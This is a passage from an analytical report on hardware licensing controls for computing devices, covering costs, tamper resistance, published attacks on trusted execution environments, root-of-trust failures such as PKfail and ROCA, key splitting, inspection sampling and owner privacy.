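
Microcontrollers would account for nearly all of the cost but almost none of the computing power. On the earlier estimate, a year's production of microcontrollers has the combined speed of about a thousand H100s, which would cost about $30 million to buy. Controlling those microcontrollers would cost $20 billion a year, or $2 billion even at ten cents a chip.

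A dollar is probably too much for a microcontroller and far too little for an accelerator with a tamper-proof enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest that overhead might rise from "e.g. 5% to 10%" if rival countries each supplied their own security components. They chose these numbers to illustrate a point about AI chips and did not measure them. At those rates, the overhead would be $1,500 to $3,000 on a $30,000 accelerator. On a 50-cent microcontroller it would be 2.5 to 5 cents, less than the seven cents of silicon in the OpenTitan example.

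### Could the hardware already in phones and PCs do the job?

The most serious objection to these estimates is that billions of devices already contain much of the hardware. CNAS makes this argument about chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Many recent PC processors include the functions of a trusted platform module, so the PC needs no separate chip. Google's Pixel phones have a security chip called Titan M, which inspired OpenTitan. Microsoft developed its Pluton security processor with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Petrie and Aarne point out that many Intel processors contain the Management Engine, a small built-in computer that Intel has used to deter theft and unlock paid features.

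Large production runs also reduce the cost of each chip. If a billion phones share one certified design, $100 million in development costs adds ten cents to each phone. The extra hardware might therefore cost less than a dollar per new phone or PC.

This hardware still lacks several things a regulator would need. A trusted platform module can keep a counter that nobody can turn back, which would help prevent people from reusing old licences, but it can't measure how much work a graphics card has done or stop the card from working. Manufacturers also control the signing keys for their firmware, so a regulator would need their cooperation or a new set of keys. Most of these parts offer limited protection against an owner who is willing to open the device.

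Existing phones and PCs are good evidence that secure boot and attestation can have little effect on a device's price, speed or power use. They are weaker evidence about metering and enforcement, and no evidence about microcontrollers that have no protected key.

### Who would pay?

Companies that make accelerators could probably absorb a few hundred dollars per chip, because they earn large profits on each one. Makers of cheap microcontrollers could absorb much less, and if every competitor faced the same rule, they would pass most of the cost on to buyers. An extra dollar adds 0.1% to the price of a $1,000 phone but 2% to the price of a $50 one, so the people with the least money would face the largest percentage increase.

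Governments could reduce the burden on small chip makers by paying for a shared design, its certification and secure factories where any company could have keys installed. That would shift the cost to taxpayers. Manufacturers could also save money by putting one security chip in each car or appliance, but that chip would have to control all the other processors to satisfy a universal rule. Some companies would probably avoid the expense by replacing a programmable microcontroller with a fixed circuit, which the rule would not cover.

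## Can a device resist tampering by its own owner?

The security chips already in phones and PCs mostly protect the owner from thieves and malware. With a usage licence, the owner is the one with a reason to break the protection. The owner can work in private for months, and can buy ten identical phones and ruin nine of them while learning how. A thief or a dishonest data-centre technician rarely has these advantages.

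The makers of trusted execution environments do not claim to stop an owner who has physical access to the chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's version, which protects a cloud customer's virtual machine, assumes that the software managing the server is hostile but that whoever houses the server will not physically attack the chip. In most clouds one company runs that software and houses the server, so the customer has to trust the company's technicians even though it does not trust the company's software. AMD also does not promise that the virtual machine will keep running, because whoever controls the power can shut it off.

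A usage licence still works without a guarantee that the chip will keep running, because an owner who cuts the power only stops their own chip. Trusting whoever houses the machine is a serious problem, because if the controls covered all computing devices, that person would usually be the owner.

### What an enclosure can do

A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone has opened it, as a broken seal does. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open without ruining it. A tamper-responsive device detects an attempt to open it and responds, usually by erasing its keys. "Tamper-proof" should mean that nobody can get in at all. That is an aim, and no product has been shown to achieve it.

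FlexHEG's enclosure is tamper-responsive, though its designers call it tamper-proof. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes how it might work. A fine mesh of conducting wire surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the processor that checks the rules. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone drills or cuts through it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, rapid temperature changes and disturbances in the supply voltage. A battery powers the sensors while the device is unplugged, and if the battery dies, the device responds as it would to tampering.

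The tamper response begins by erasing the secret keys. This is enough for a control that only supplies evidence, because a chip can't sign reports without its key. But it can't enforce a usage licence, because the arithmetic circuits work without a key. The designers therefore suggest permanently disabling the chip. They could spread thousands or millions of one-way fuses through its circuits, with capacitors to supply the energy to blow them after a power cut. They also suggest nanothermite, a material that would destroy the chip with heat, though they acknowledge that it might be unsafe. In their 2025 design, Petrie and colleagues make permanent disabling optional and keep the tamper response separate from the processor that checks the rules, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

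A phone's enclosure would have much less heat to let out, but false alarms would be a bigger problem. Phones fall on concrete, freeze in parked cars and go to repair shops, where an honest repairer would set off the same sensors as an attacker. If false alarms destroyed one in every 10,000 phones each year, they would destroy 100,000 out of a billion. A laptop left in a cupboard would also destroy itself when its sensor battery ran down.

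Companies have sold enclosures of this kind for over 20 years, mainly for hardware security modules, the sealed units in which banks and other organisations keep their most important keys. Card payment terminals contain a cheaper version, with a mesh, a battery and memory that loses its keys when someone opens the case. These terminals are a useful precedent because they spend years in shops whose staff may be dishonest. But the bank will reject a terminal that has lost its keys, which makes it useless to a thief, so its maker has no need to destroy the processor.

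Payment terminals have also failed. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson at the University of Cambridge showed that criminals could use simple tools to tap two certified models that were common in Britain. Judging by the public literature, the best enclosures are much harder to defeat, but Petrie and colleagues say it is unclear whether a state could defeat them and how much that would cost per device.

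### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

Trusted execution environments show how well chips resist tampering without an enclosure. They encrypt data on its way to memory, so anyone who taps the connection should learn nothing useful. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that got around this protection on servers, each using a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

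Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says the board costs less than 50 euros and that the team used it to extract sensitive information protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. According to SecurityWeek, both companies replied that their products were not meant to stop attacks requiring physical access. Intel added that a memory-encryption feature on some of its server processors could provide extra protection, and urged customers to guard their machines. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could remove the weakness.

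WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke SGX's attestation. An operator could run supposedly protected work outside SGX and still present a valid report that it was inside (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the boards in these two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Intel again called WireTap out of scope.

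Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. The WireTap researchers then extended their work to current servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). They attacked a fully updated Intel server and extracted the key that certifies its attestations, which let them sign valid reports for work that had no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips, even though AMD had added a feature to block earlier attacks of this type. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost under $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000.

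Chuang and colleagues got around Nvidia's protection without opening a GPU. They used their forged Intel reports and a genuine report from a GPU in another computer to pass Nvidia's check while running AI work unprotected. An H100's own memory is inside the chip's package, where a board of this kind cannot reach it, so the result does not show that someone could remove a licence check from the GPU for $1,000.

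AMD says it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel left its earlier position unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025), and an Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully protecting memory would make servers significantly more expensive to own. Nvidia said that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk.

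DDRop, an attack published in September 2026, makes the processor accept old data from memory as current. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200. On Intel's TDX, the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and could forge attestations. The effect on AMD's chips was more limited. Both companies again said the attack fell outside their threat models. No simple software patch is possible.

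The three attacks of 2025 all depend on a compromise in how Intel and AMD encrypt server memory. The same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Encryption that changes with every write would prevent this, but it is slow when a server has terabytes of memory to protect.

Intel's first version of SGX did use the stronger kind. Intel put it in PCs, partly to stop owners from copying films, and it protected at most a few hundred megabytes of memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that it resisted this class of attack, but that Intel discontinued it. The PC version had better protection against this kind of tampering than the server versions that followed. However, a software attack called Foreshadow extracted its attestation keys in 2018.

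Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Asad and colleagues conclude instead that the attacks show AMD was right to leave physical security to whoever runs the building. Their answer is reasonable for a cloud customer who can choose a careful provider, but it doesn't help a regulator whose licence has to work on a device in the owner's home.

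Chip makers can do more against physical tampering when they choose to. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes in December 2025 for an attack that needed physical access, even though the company considered it out of scope. AMD is also preparing chips that have a layer of sensors bonded to the back of the silicon and will not start if someone tampers with the layer or removes it. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027, for uses such as defence and finance, and that AMD says tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. Such a layer would fit in a phone more easily than a sealed box would, but AMD has not announced one for consumer devices.

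### How long did games consoles hold out?

Console makers have spent decades trying to stop owners from running unapproved software on hardware that sells for a few hundred dollars. The table shows how long after each console's launch someone first publicly demonstrated unapproved software running outside the maker's controls.

| Console | Launch | Public break | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | 6 months |
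| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Early 2007 | About 15 months |
| Wii | November 2006 | Early 2008 | About 15 months |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | 3 years 9 months |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | December 2015 | About 2 years |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years |
| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 | About 2 years |

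These dates are only a rough guide, because some breaks give more access than others. The Xbox 360 ran copied games months before it ran unapproved programs, and a more limited break of the Xbox One appeared in 2024. The PlayStation 5 break worked only on consoles without recent updates.

Andrew Huang, then a graduate student at MIT, broke the first Xbox's security by reading a secret key as it passed between two chips on the circuit board. Microsoft kept the Xbox One's most sensitive keys and start-up code inside the main processor, and its security held for longer than the console was on sale. This is good evidence that a mass-market device can resist tampering by its owners for longer than most people keep one.

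Microsoft had also removed much of the motive for hacking the Xbox One. From 2016, owners could pay about $20 to put an ordinary console into a developer mode and run their own programs. Sony, by contrast, withdrew the PlayStation 3's option to install Linux in April 2010, after a hacker had used it to partially break the console's security. A commercial device that unlocked the console was on sale by August. A regulator could not copy Microsoft's approach if people wanted to do the very thing it had forbidden.

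Console makers can also get owners to install updates that close known flaws by requiring those updates for new games and online play, and a regulator might be able to do the same. Petrie and colleagues propose that each new licence for an AI chip specify the oldest firmware version the chip may run. This would force honest owners to install fixes, but it would not affect someone who had already disabled the licence check.

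### Guards and cameras

After TEE.fail, many of the affected services stopped relying on the chip alone. Chuang and colleagues report that services have moved towards checking that a server is in a trusted data centre, and that some are drawing up lists of individual processors known to be in secure places. Secret Network, a blockchain service, had already responded to WireTap by refusing new machines and drawing up a list of approved ones. All these measures depend on physical security where the machines are kept.

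In an AI data centre, cameras can record who opens a server, a registry can show which chip belongs in which rack, and an inspector can compare the two. If one seal is broken, the inspector can examine every neighbouring chip the same day. With these checks, a tamper-evident seal may be enough, provided that the regulator can tolerate discovering a violation after it has begun.

A seal on a home gaming card is of little use unless someone inspects it. Inspectors would have to enter homes or ask people to mail in their cards, and finding one altered card would do little to help them locate others. A registry would also go out of date each time someone sold a PC or gave it to a relative. Phones would be even harder to check because people carry them around all day.

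Location checks cannot replace physically guarding the chip. They depend on a secret key in the chip, and an owner who extracts that key can leave it in a small computer at the approved address while the chip runs somewhere else. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". The regulator would know that nearly all home computers were in places it could not guard.

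### One device or every device of a model

The four memory attacks require the attacker to visit each server whose data they want, although they could reuse the equipment. An owner trying to disable enclosures would similarly have to work on each one, and would also risk destroying the chip.

Other attacks work on every device of the same model. The Nintendo Switch had a flaw in its start-up code, which no update could change. Once researchers published the flaw, anyone could use it on any of the more than 15 million consoles already sold, and Nintendo could fix only the consoles it had not yet made. In 2020, researchers found a comparable flaw, called Starbleed, in AMD's older programmable chips, and said that only replacing the chip could fix it.

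Some attacks that work on every processor of a given model need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only method of extracting the secret used for attestation on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. Another flaw, covered by Tom's Hardware, let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports, and AMD has since released a patch. Cloud companies usually install such patches because their customers demand it, but an owner who wants to escape a licence has good reason to leave the flaw unpatched.

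An attacker can also use a key stolen from one device to forge reports from others, as happened with the forged Intel reports, though the regulator may notice reports from a hundred places signed with the same key and cancel it. This threatens location verification and workload attestation more than licences, because a chip that checks its own licence still has to be opened individually. If many devices share a secret, however, stealing it from one can compromise every device of that model.

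### Does the protection have to be perfect?

Petrie and colleagues would ideally make tampering impossible, but they also offer an easier goal, which is to make it so expensive per device that it is not worthwhile. Supporters of a universal control could say the same about gaming cards. A few hobbyists might unlock their own, but a project that needed thousands would have to repeat the work each time. Its cost would be:

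**total cost = research + working devices needed × (price + labour) ÷ share that survive**

Suppose a hidden project needs 2,000 gaming cards at $2,000 each. At the speeds assumed earlier, and if splitting the work among them caused no slowdown, the cards could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 58 days. Unrestricted cards would cost $4 million in total. The figures below for altered cards assume $500 of labour for each attempt at physical tampering and exclude research costs.

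| Type of break | Cost per working card | Cost of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Published software that works on every card | $2,000 | $4 million |
| Physical work, with 80% surviving | $3,125 | $6.25 million |
| Physical work, with 10% surviving | $25,000 | $50 million |

A software exploit that works on every card of the same model leaves the project's budget unchanged. Getting past an ordinary physical barrier raises it by about half, which might discourage a small group but probably not a company or a state. Only an enclosure that destroyed most of the cards during tampering would change the decision, because each usable gaming card would then cost nearly as much as an H100, which is five times as fast.

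Even a strong barrier to tampering helps only if there is no cheaper way to get computing power. If the project can buy older cards without controls for $3,000 each, it has no reason to pay $25,000 to alter a new one. The calculation also assumes that one organisation pays for all the work. In a volunteer network, 2,000 people could each unlock their own card, or pay a local shop to do it, as many console owners did. No one person would have to pay the full $50 million, though losing nine cards out of ten would still deter most of them.

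The argument also holds only if the danger depends on large numbers of devices. Bostrom's reasoning against exempting anyone applies if one home computer could cause a catastrophe, and in that case one altered computer would be enough to cause it. An imperfect control can make it harder to assemble a hidden cluster of gaming cards, but it protects much less against a single determined owner with a laptop, the person a rule covering every laptop would most need to stop.

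## What happens if every device depends on the same root of trust?

A failure at the root of trust could affect billions of devices, because they would all rely on the same few signing keys, the same circuit designs and the same updates. It could disable the control on all of them, or stop them all from working in the same week. By contrast, an owner who breaks the protection on one laptop removes the control only from that laptop.

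A shared root of trust could fail in four main ways: a thief copies a signing key, engineers build the same flaw into every chip, the operators send out a faulty update or let a certificate expire, or whoever holds the key abuses it. PCs and identity cards have already suffered leaked keys, shared flaws and bad updates on a large scale, but those devices didn't need a regulator's permission to run.

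### When a signing key leaks

A private signing key can be as short as 32 bytes, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. With the regulator's licence key, the thief could issue unlimited licences for any device. Every device would keep working, so the regulator might take years to notice the theft. With a manufacturer's firmware key, the thief could sign an update that removes the licence check, or one that shuts the device down and blocks any later repair. The thief would still need a way to deliver the update, such as a hacked update server.

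PC makers have been careless with such keys. Secure boot on a PC depends on a master key called the Platform Key. American Megatrends International, which supplies start-up firmware to many PC makers, put a test key in its sample code and expected each maker to replace it. Many didn't, although the key's certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". *PKfail*, a report by Binarly, the security company that disclosed the problem in July 2024, counts almost 900 affected models, with firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024. Someone had also posted the private half of one key on a public website, in a file protected by a four-character password.

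After the disclosure, people sent in 10,095 firmware images for checking. LABScon's *PKfail* (2024), a set of conference slides, reports untrusted keys in 791 of them, including firmware from cash machines and voting machines.

Manufacturers could fix PKfail with new firmware, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, pointed owners to a tool for replacing the key. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) found in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that the share of affected firmware fell sharply after the disclosure. By May 2025, they had seen no affected device released that year.

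Some leaks are much harder to repair. In April 2023, a ransomware gang stole files from the PC maker MSI and published them. The files included four private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's check on the first firmware a PC runs, and the leak of those keys affected 116 MSI products. Manufacturers fuse a fingerprint of the matching public key into the hardware, so they cannot easily replace the key. Matrosov and Pagani were still finding leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025.

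A licensed device would have the same problem. Fixing the regulator's public key in fuses stops an attacker from replacing it, but also stops the regulator from retiring it if the matching private key is stolen. Some chips avoid this by storing several public keys and retiring them one at a time. The regulator would still have to get the order to change keys to every device, and any device that missed it would reject its next licence.

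### A flaw in every chip

Even if nobody steals a key, the chips may generate keys that an attacker can work out. In RSA, a widely used signature system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. The system is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from their product. The German chip maker Infineon used a shortcut to generate them, and every prime had this form:

**p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)**

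*M* is a product of small primes and is the same for all keys of a given length, so an attacker knows *M* and only has to find *k* and *a*. For each guess at *a*, a known algebraic method tests whether a suitable *k* exists. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) estimates the cost of breaking a common 2,048-bit key without access to the device at $20,000 to $40,000.

The flaw had been in security-certified chips since at least 2012. Nemec and colleagues found it in January 2017, told Infineon in February and announced it in October. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) estimates that the flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide, in passports, access cards and the trusted platform modules of PCs.

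About 800,000 Estonian national identity cards contained the vulnerable chips. Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017) reports that Estonians use these cards to vote, collect prescriptions and make bank transfers. The government suspended the cards' certificates in early November, after researchers announced an attack that CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) describes as more than ten times faster than the previous one in some cases. Cardholders had until the end of March 2018 to renew their certificates.

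Most owners could update their cards from home, because Estonia had built a system for doing so over the internet. The cards' firmware also contained other cryptographic code, and the authority says the damage would have been much worse without it. A microcontroller with a few kilobytes of memory has no room for backup code like this.

If the device keys in a universal control system had a similar flaw, the regulator would have to choose between cancelling the keys, which would lock out honest owners, and accepting reports that might be forged. Few people would spend $20,000 to break one gaming card's key and forge its reports. But if the regulator had generated its own licence key on a flawed chip, an attacker could break that one key for the same sum and license every device in the world.

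### A bad update, or a date that nobody changed

A valid signature proves who sent an update, but not that the update works. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its protection software. The file made the software look for 21 values where only 20 existed, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike said 97% were working again six days later.

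If 10 billion licensed devices installed an update at a steady rate over a week, about 77 million would receive it in the first 78 minutes. If the update were faulty and each of those devices needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would take 19 million hours. Testing the update on a few thousand devices first would probably reveal a fault that crashes every machine, but would miss one that appears only on a certain date, and there may not be time to test an urgent security fix this way.

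In 2026, Microsoft had to replace the 2011 certificates that secure boot uses on Windows PCs. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), one expired on 24 June, another on 27 June and the last on 19 October. Microsoft had been installing replacements since 2024, but many PCs still lacked them when the first certificate expired.

The expiry of Secure Boot certificates on Windows devices did not cause a mass shutdown. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) had said that PCs without the new certificates would start and operate normally, and Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* reports the same after the October deadline. However, these PCs miss new protections for the start-up process, and some, including HP's business PCs from 2018 and earlier, will never get them.

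Switching to the new certificates caused more trouble than the expiry of the old ones. Windows Central's *A recent HP laptop BIOS bug is leaving high-end Windows 11 PCs* reports that faulty HP firmware left some laptops unusable from April. In July, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026), someone who managed more than 7,000 HP machines said that installing the certificates still sent test machines to a recovery screen, even with the latest firmware. Microsoft (2025) suggested turning secure boot off on PCs that would not start with the new certificates. A regulator could hardly offer a similar workaround, because it would let owners turn off the licence check.

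The expiry went smoothly largely because PCs still start when their certificates have expired. A usage licence, however, works only if the device stops when the licence expires. Firmware makers are also poor at keeping certificates current. Matrosov and Pagani examined 21,610 firmware images that contained a certificate for one of Intel's security checks, and over 67% had an expired one. The expired certificates did no harm, but they would have disabled any device built to stop on expiry.

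*Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft will next replace the certificates for Windows Update itself. A missed change could be harder to repair this time, because the PC could lose access to Windows Update, which Microsoft would normally use to send a fix.

### When the key holder is the attacker

The legitimate holder of a licence key could refuse licences to a newspaper, an opposition party or an enemy's hospitals, and blame a technical fault. The holder could also issue unlimited licences to its own armed forces while everyone else obeyed the limits.

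Manufacturers already have some of this power. In 2022, Russian troops took John Deere farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and found that someone had locked them remotely. Few people outside Russia objected, but the same lock would work on a tractor in its owner's field.

Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous case, involving AI chips whose rules expire unless several states sign an update. One state secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign. When the current rules expire, its rivals' chips lock while its own keep running. If the same control covered every device, the rivals would lose their phones, banks and factories too. Aarne and Petrie say that enforcement should be limited to specialised AI chips and kept out of people's personal communication devices.

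### Splitting the key

A regulator can reduce these risks by requiring several parties to sign, each with its own key or a share of one key. One way to split a key so that any two holders can use it is to choose a straight line whose height at zero is the key and give each holder a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could have any height at zero. A curve that takes three points to determine would require three holders. Threshold signatures let the holders sign without ever assembling the whole key.

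If *k* of *n* holders must sign, a thief needs *k* keys or shares, and a group that wants to stop every device needs *n* − *k* + 1 holders to refuse. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed *n*, making theft harder makes a shutdown easier. The table assumes that each holder has an independent 1% chance a year of losing its key or share to the same thief.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that stop every device | Chance of a successful theft in a year |
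|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% |

Aarne and Petrie would require every approving state to sign new rules, but only a majority to extend the current ones, so that one state could not lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If a single signature were enough for an extension, a state could secretly keep the old rules running in its own data centres. They also suggest keeping each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting updates.

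The internet's address system splits control of its main key among people who meet several times a year to use it. In February 2020, a broken safe delayed one meeting by four days. Users noticed nothing, because each meeting produces signatures for months ahead. A licensing body could also split control of its key and sign licenses months ahead, if it accepted that pausing devices would take longer.

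Split keys protect well against theft and against abuse by one holder. They do much less against mistakes, since all the signers may approve an update that passed the same inadequate tests. The shares can also be compromised together if every holder uses the same flawed security chip, as many organisations did before the ROCA vulnerability was discovered. And if the code that checks the signatures has a flaw, an attacker may not need any signatures.

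### More roots, or fewer?

Another remedy is to divide the devices among independent roots, perhaps one for each manufacturer or country. With 10 billion devices and an independent 1% chance of failure for each root in a year, the formula used earlier for random inspections gives:

| Number of roots | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Devices affected by each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 billion |
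| 10 | 9.6% | 1 billion |
| 100 | 63% | 100 million |

The average number of devices affected per year is 100 million in every row. With a hundred roots, a worldwide shutdown is very unlikely, but about one root fails each year. That suits someone who mainly fears a shutdown, but not a regulator trying to prevent hidden AI training, because an attacker who needs a few thousand gaming cards can use whichever root is weakest.

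The calculation also assumes that each of a hundred organisations would guard its key as well as a single organisation would. Matrosov and Pagani found six different Platform Keys in Acer's firmware and 154 in Lenovo's. They note that a small number of keys is easier to protect, but that with many keys, the leak of any one affects fewer devices. Separate roots also may not be independent. In PKfail, competing manufacturers shipped the same key because they had bought firmware from the same supplier.

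Security is weakest when every device accepts a signature from any root. Web browsers do this with the companies that vouch for websites. In 2011, a hacker broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and issued a false certificate for Google. Someone then used it to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran, although Google had never been DigiNotar's customer.

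### Open designs and rival processors

Aarne and Petrie recommend open designs because commercial chip makers hurry to release products and customers can rarely judge their security. Outside experts could check an open design for mistakes, but deliberate weaknesses are harder to find. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of hiding such weaknesses in encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states develop the most sensitive parts together and make each other justify every choice.

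ROCA is a strong argument for open review, since official certifiers missed the flaw for years in code that outsiders could not read. But open review can be slow too. OpenSSL, open-source code that protected much of the web, contained the Heartbleed flaw for two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

States that will not accept a common design could each supply a processor. In Aarne and Petrie's version, two rival blocs each build a processor to the same specification, everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A back door in one processor therefore can't authorise anything by itself. Other countries could trust the device as long as they believed the two blocs would not collude. Both blocs would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting it inside two enclosures, one from each bloc.

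If devices run only when processors from both blocs agree, neither bloc can secretly authorize a use alone, but either can shut devices down. A hidden command that made one processor give a wrong answer would lock the device, and so would an accidental fault. If such faults occurred on average once per 1,000 years of use on each device, about 10 million of 10 billion devices would lock every year.

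Two teams may also make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that programmers had written independently to the same specification. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

### Testing one chip in 1,000

A good design is no help if a factory secretly builds something else. If inspectors test one finished device in 1,000, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, each compromised chip has a 99.9% chance of escaping. This is where the 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 comes from:

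**1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%**

(A footnote in their report describes this formula as the chance that none is sampled, but it gives the chance that at least one is.)

The result depends on the number of compromised chips and the sampling rate, but not on total production. If 1,000 of 10 billion chips were compromised, inspectors would have to test 10 million to have the same 63% chance of finding at least one. At the $100 per test assumed earlier, that would cost $1 billion. The table compares this with a much smaller sample, assuming that the tests detect every compromised chip.

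| Compromised chips among 10 billion | Chance of finding at least one with 10 million tests | Chance with 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The smaller sample, which costs $10 million, is enough to catch a plot to sabotage a million devices. Neither sample is much use against a hundred altered chips meant for one government ministry. Aarne and Petrie propose assigning finished devices to customers at random. If 1,000 of 10 billion devices were compromised, a ministry that received 10,000 random ones would have about a one in 1,000 chance of getting a compromised one. This could work for accelerators that a few companies order in bulk, but it would be harder for phones and cars, because buyers choose a particular model from a particular shop.

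Sampling also can't find a flaw in the approved design. Every chip the inspectors test will match that design, flaw included, so Infineon's chips would have passed.

### Should a device fail open or closed?

A device that fails open keeps working when it can't confirm its permission, and one that fails closed stops. Microsoft's certificate expiry was almost harmless because devices failed open, but a usage licence has to fail closed, so a long enough failure at the root shuts down the devices that depend on it.

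A shutdown could also disable the equipment needed to end it. In October 2021, a faulty network change took Facebook's services offline. The outage lasted about six hours, partly because the change also broke the tools engineers needed for the repair. Under a universal control, the licence servers, mobile networks and power stations would all contain licensed processors. The regulator would have to exempt these processors or give them separate roots of trust, and somebody could divert any exempt processor.

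Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise for AI chips, though they think it would be very hard to build into early versions. When its rules expired, a chip would fall back to small-scale computing instead of stopping. They would set the limit at roughly the computing power that malicious users could get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips. A phone, a laptop or a single gaming card would already be below that limit, so it could work normally without a valid licence. This would remove the danger of a mass shutdown of ordinary devices, but also most of the reason for licensing them.

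## Can devices prove compliance without exposing their owners?

Under a universal control, devices would send reports regularly, even though a mass shutdown might never happen. A laptop that renewed its licence every week for five years would contact the regulator about 260 times. Because ordinary attestation ties every report to the chip's factory key, anyone who collects the reports can link all 260. Each report also lists the laptop's firmware versions and comes from an internet address that often reveals which town the laptop is in. If the owner gives a name even once, perhaps to claim on a warranty, that name attaches to the whole history.

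The same key could link records that different organisations hold. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard for signing in with a passkey or security key, warns that attestation keys can be used to track users or link their separate online identities. A regulator only needs to know that some genuine device has a valid licence. Cryptographers have worked for more than 20 years on ways to prove this without revealing anything else.

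### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999, Intel announced a much milder identifier. Each Pentium III processor would contain a unique 96-bit serial number that any program could read. The Register's *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (2000), a leaked Intel briefing for PC makers, presents the number as a way for companies to track their PCs and for shoppers to prove their identity. The chip did not broadcast the number and worked normally whether or not anyone read it.

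Privacy groups called a boycott over Intel's processor serial number and turned the "Intel Inside" logo into "Big Brother Inside". The American Civil Liberties Union's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* compared the number to a Social Security number. Intel had planned to let owners switch the number off, but it would have come back on at every restart. Within hours of the boycott call, the company promised software that would keep it off by default, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*. David Banisar of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that websites could still require the number for entry.

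The switch had a technical weakness too. The German magazine *c't* claimed that software could turn the number back on. In its briefing, Intel said this required a hardware reset, but conceded that some PCs reset the processor whenever they woke from sleep. Intel's control program therefore checked every 15 seconds and switched the number off again if necessary.

Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, objected that a processor's ID number would not prevent fraud, because a website could not verify the number it received. Attestation solves that problem with a signature, but it makes the privacy problem worse because owners can no longer protect themselves by sending a false number.

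Intel left the serial number out of its next processor. An Intel source said the company wanted to avoid another privacy campaign (McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*). Officially, Intel denied that privacy groups had forced the change. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) quotes a spokesman who said security companies had not adopted the feature, and Microsoft said it had never used it.

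The episode is therefore weaker evidence of a public revolt than it may seem. Intel counted a hundred or more queries a day about privacy, compared with thousands a day about a calculation fault in its 1994 Pentium. A small campaign defeated a feature that few customers wanted. A government with a strong reason for its rule might resist such pressure for longer, but it could not offer an off switch, as Intel did.

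### Hiding in a batch

If every chip had the same signing key, a signed report would show that it came from a genuine chip without showing which one. But if an owner extracted the key from one chip, nobody could trust reports from any of them.

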